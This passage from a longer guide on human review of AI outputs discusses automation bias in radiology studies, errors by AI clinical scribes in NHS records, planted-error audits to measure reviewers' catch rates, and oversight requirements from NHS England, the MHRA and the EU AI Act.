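Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the clearest experimental estimate of this bias, from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

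| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right (%) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

These radiologists had the mammograms in front of them, so showing reviewers the source does not guarantee that they will trust it over the AI. The percentages don't carry over directly to practice, because hardly anyone would keep using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The direction of this bias is unclear. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be after months of good suggestions.

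Experience helped more in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Similarly, in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainee radiologists on malignant cases, while advanced trainees did about as well as before.

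Reviewers may also resist a wrong AI suggestion better if they form their own view first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted each radiograph before they saw the AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 among students, and correct feedback raised it by 13.4. In the mammogram experiment, the gap between right and wrong suggestions was 37 to 60 points. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

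Warning reviewers that an AI system is unreliable seems to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after such a warning.

All these experiments concern ratings or diagnoses of medical images, whereas a doctor checking a scribe's note has to spot one false sentence among many true ones. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias worse, but reports no study that tested this directly.

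### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Much of the research on editing concerns AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the trials with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. But an edit may change the tone or length and leave a false statement in place, so a high editing rate does not prove that clinicians catch most errors.

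*RadMatch* (2026), which presents a method for grading radiology reports, comes closer to measuring one. The researchers planted errors in reports, and four board-certified radiologists logged every error they saw without knowing how many there were. They logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading in reports with five to seven planted errors, and 2.7 in reports with three or four. Even if every logged error was a planted one, they found at most 84% of the planted errors in the first group and 90% in the second. The real shares are probably lower, since many reports contained more than the minimum number of planted errors. These radiologists were also only looking for errors, which is easier than reviewing notes between patients. On the other hand, they may have noticed some planted changes and decided that they were not errors.

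Studies of AI scribes mostly depend on doctors reporting the errors they notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom were using a scribe. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of documents. 41% said they corrected nearly every document, while 16% said they corrected one in ten or fewer. The 16% may have better software or may read less carefully, and the survey doesn't establish which. About half of the users called the errors insignificant or minor. They reported more errors when several people were in the room and when the patient had a complex history.

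*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a more structured trial from July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They also rated the harm each error could do if uncorrected. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited random notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed every note before submitting it.

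A doctor who misses a fabricated detail when signing a note may well miss it again in a self-audit. To calculate a catch rate, someone else has to compare the drafts with the recordings and list the errors independently.

### Errors that patients found

Some errors do reach the record. Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began to investigate after people told its local branches about mistakes. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), draws on 44 accounts from a short survey open to anyone. It describes several patients who noticed an error that a health professional had missed. One patient, who also works in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary, which the service eventually corrected and called a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read notes in the NHS app that did not match what they remembered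 or had meant to say.

*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, a Next Web article relaying a Guardian report, describes a case from the same warning. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. A reviewer who had not seen the test result would see nothing odd in the shortened phrase.

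The 44 accounts cannot give an error rate. People chose whether to take part, and those with a bad experience had more reason to. Nobody knows how many notes the scribes wrote for this group, or how many errors the patients failed to recognise. Healthwatch England also ran a representative poll of 4,039 adults, but it asked about opinions and awareness and did not check records. Of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe, so few of them would have been looking for its mistakes.

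The accounts also don't show why the errors got through. The clinician may have read the note and missed the error, or signed it without reading it. Better evidence on the screen would help in the first case, while in the second the clinic has to make time for reading. Healthwatch England says nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes. One patient told it that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

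### Making errors easier to catch

A reviewer should see each claim next to its evidence. For an invoice, the screen can show the model's total beside an enlarged crop of the total on the page. For a clinical note, clicking on "Takes warfarin" should play the few seconds in which the patient talks about it. A doctor who has to open another program and search a ten-minute recording will rarely check the claim.

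NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that organisations adopting scribes ask whether users can review the transcript. They should also ask for access to the audio, because reviewers can't identify the speech recogniser's mistakes from the transcript alone.

For a few critical values, the reviewer can read the source before seeing the draft. The clerk types the total from the image before the software shows the model's figure and flags any difference. This takes a few seconds longer than clicking "approve", but the clerk can't just go along with the model. A doctor can similarly write down the drugs, doses and next steps before opening the note. Doing this for every sentence would amount to writing the note by hand.

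Notes are easiest to check while the doctor still remembers the consultation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells professionals to check every note within a time that "allows for a meaningful review". It also offers sample wording for clinicians to tell patients that the recording will be deleted once the notes have been checked. Deletion protects privacy, but it may make the doctor's review the last chance to compare the note with what people said. If a patient disputes the note a month later, it can only be checked against the patient's and the doctor's memories. A clinic that wants to audit its reviews has to keep some recordings for longer, with a legal basis and a clear explanation to patients.

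### Planted errors

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find. If they find 35 of 50, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. At those rates, reviewers would miss between 57 and 132 of 300 serious inventions, a range too wide for judging small improvements. If they found 140 of 200 planted errors instead, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

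Planted errors have to resemble real ones. *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* describes a careful way to make them, although it was used to test AI checkers. A trainee radiologist inserted up to seven realistic errors into each of 100 reports, and specialists then decided together which to keep. Another 20 reports had no inserted errors.

The specialists' step matters because people disagree about which errors are serious. *RadMatch* set out to plant only clinically significant errors, but its radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. If a clinic plants mostly harmless errors, it will learn little about whether its doctors catch the dangerous ones. The clean reports show how often reviewers raise false alarms. In *RadMatch*, radiologists read each of 16 reports without planted errors twice and logged only three errors, none of them significant.

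Reviewers behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the planted errors should arrive in the normal queue. Staff should agree to the testing in general but not be told the day. The errors should also be rare, because a note with five mistakes makes any reader suspicious. The safest method uses simulated patients. If the clinic alters real drafts, the software must block the note until somebody has removed the planted error, whether or not the reviewer found it.

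The exercise can also raise the catch rate, because it gives reviewers errors to find and shows them which ones they missed. A clinic can check whether it does by comparing the catch rate in the first round with the rate in later rounds, as long as each round uses new errors.

### What a sign-off box adds

Many systems require the reviewer to tick a box confirming that the output is correct. The box records who is responsible, which matters after a mistake, and it may remind some reviewers to read the output. But it doesn't show them the evidence or give them time to look at it.

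In the United Kingdom, whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends partly on clinician review. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July by the regulator of medicines and medical devices, explains that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. A product that saves its notes without review and orders tests by itself is a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians is concerned about the burden this places on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a similar complaint from doctors and patient advocates that doctors now have to judge the accuracy of products without being trained to assess them.

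In its guidance, the MHRA tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first, and treats warnings as the weakest form of protection. This supports some scepticism about tick boxes, since one that reads "I have checked this note" is not much stronger than a warning.

An organisation can test whether its confirmation box helps by planting the same kinds of error for reviewers who have the box and reviewers who don't. It needs about 120 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share caught from 70% to 85%. Asking the doctor to confirm each drug, dose and diagnosis separately, with the relevant audio or text alongside, would probably work better. Doctors could still get into the habit of clicking without checking, so this version needs the same test.

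The time between opening a note and signing it can reveal the worst cases of inadequate review. A 400-word note takes about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds has not read it. A longer gap is less informative, because the note may just have been open on the screen.

Another option is to move some of the responsibility to the organisation. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a proposal by Green (2022) that would require institutions to justify and evaluate a system, with democratic review and approval. For a hospital, this could mean measuring and publishing the rate at which its doctors catch the system's errors before it relies on their signatures as a safeguard.

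### What NHS England and the EU AI Act require

NHS England's page for professionals, last edited on 7 May 2026, holds users of AI scribes accountable for what enters the record. They must check every note and correct any mistakes before adding it. If the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may also need to check the translation.

The guidance for organisations, now in its third version, requires users to approve any output before the organisation acts on it. It calls for continuing audits of the notes and a way to report errors. It also tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and lists automation bias among the risks to control.

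NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent jointly with the MHRA on 29 July, tells boards to make sure all this is in place, along with staff training. Contracts should let the organisation check performance throughout their term, including when the supplier updates the AI model. The letter leaves each organisation to decide how many errors the review must catch and how long it should take. More demands may follow. Law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026) reports that on 6 August the Health Services Safety Investigations Body opened a formal investigation into the use of these tools in NHS hospitals.

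In the European Union, European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight as amended up to 27 July 2026. They cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
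- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or override the output
- stop the system

When certain systems identify someone from a distance by biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. A company that uses AI to process invoices or draft clinical notes has to check whether its system falls into either group.

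The AI Act's duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little, given the chest X-ray result. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act places this duty mainly on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The paper also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. It would be easier to check the measured share of errors reviewers catch than to check how aware they are of the bias.

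### People who cannot check the source

In the experiment with food packages, blind users found half of a prototype's errors, and they could at least feel the package and take more photographs. Touch doesn't help them check a colour, a printed date or a face across the room. Deaf people who read a live transcript have similar difficulty checking it against the sound.

Grounding offers blind users little, because they can't see a box drawn around the evidence. The app could read out the exact words on the label, but those words come from the same model and may be just as wrong. An independent check has to come from something other than the model. A barcode can identify a packaged product, and services such as Be My Eyes connect blind users with sighted volunteers by video. Many people use an app to avoid asking somebody, so human help is better kept for medicines, allergens and other cases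 where a mistake could injure them.

If the user can't catch any of the errors, the limit on errors has to be much stricter. Suppose someone with a nut allergy checks 20 labels a week and would accept one false "contains no nuts" in ten years. That is one error in 10,400 labels, or about 0.01%. To show that the app meets this limit on labels that list nuts, a developer would have to test roughly 31,000 of them without a single false "contains no nuts", by the rule of three. Few developers will do that, so the app should look the product up by its barcode where possible, and should abstain unless it can read the whole ingredients list.

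The same applies to sighted people who never receive the source, such as an accountant who sees only the extracted totals. The share of errors they catch depends on what else they know, and it could be close to zero when the wrong figure is plausible. The organisation can simply attach the source page for them.

### Review time and time saved

Review uses up part of the time the system saves. If a scribe saves a doctor five hours a week, the low end of the Ontario government's figure, and the doctor sees 100 patients a week, the saving is three minutes per consultation. Replaying a full ten-minute recording would take more than three times that. Playing five eight-second clips takes 40 seconds, which leaves most of the saving.

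AI drafts don't always save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an evaluation of 10,679 replies to patients' messages, in which some doctors had access to drafts by GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Those doctors spent longer reading and no less time replying, and their replies were significantly longer. Across the 35 studies in the review, measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

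Scribes may do better. Healthwatch England mentions a study across nine NHS services in London in which scribes shortened appointments and allowed services to see more patients. But if a clinic uses all the saved time for more appointments, it has more notes to check and no time to review them.

If one more minute of checking per note raised the catch rate from 70% to 85%, checking 10,000 notes would take an extra 167 hours and remove 45 more inventions, or about 3.7 hours for each. Spending the extra minute only on the 4,000 treatment notes would take 67 hours and remove 36 of those 45, at under two hours for each. It seems reasonable to spend nearly two hours keeping an invented treatment out of a medical record, but not correcting the spelling of a street name. Switching to a scribe that halves the inventions would achieve about as much without using any of the doctors' time, so a clinic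 should compare the price of switching with the cost of those hours.

### Checking live outputs

Once the system is in use, somebody other than the original reviewer should regularly compare a random sample of outputs with their sources. For an AI scribe, the sample should include the recording, the scribe's first draft and the signed note from each consultation. Checking the draft against the recording reveals the scribe's errors, and any that remain in the signed note are ones the doctor missed.

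Auditing ten consultations a week takes less than two hours of listening and covers about 500 consultations a year. Suppose the auditor finds a serious invention in 15 of the 500 drafts, and five of these are still in the signed notes. The scribe's error rate is then 3%, and the doctors caught ten of the 15 errors, or 67%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 42% to 85%, so planted errors are still the better way to measure it. The sample is better for tracking the scribe's own error rate and checking that the planted errors resemble real ones. It also needs extra cases from speakers who are more exposed to errors.

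Patients and customers should have an easy way to report mistakes, because they know things that an auditor doesn't. Healthwatch England recommends telling people whom to contact if they find an error in their records after an AI scribe has been used.

All these errors belong in one log, whether a doctor, an auditor or a patient found them. Each entry should include:

- the source, or the relevant part of it, if the organisation may keep it
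- the draft and the final version
- the type of error and the harm it could have done
- the versions of the model and the prompt
- who noticed the error, and at what stage

The last item is easy to leave out, but it shows where review fails. If patients report most of the wrong drug names, the doctors' check of medicines isn't working.

The log also helps determine what to add to the tuning and test sets. After the "null demyelination" error, for instance, the tuning set gets that case, and the final test gets a dozen new recordings in which a doctor reads out a negative result in different words.
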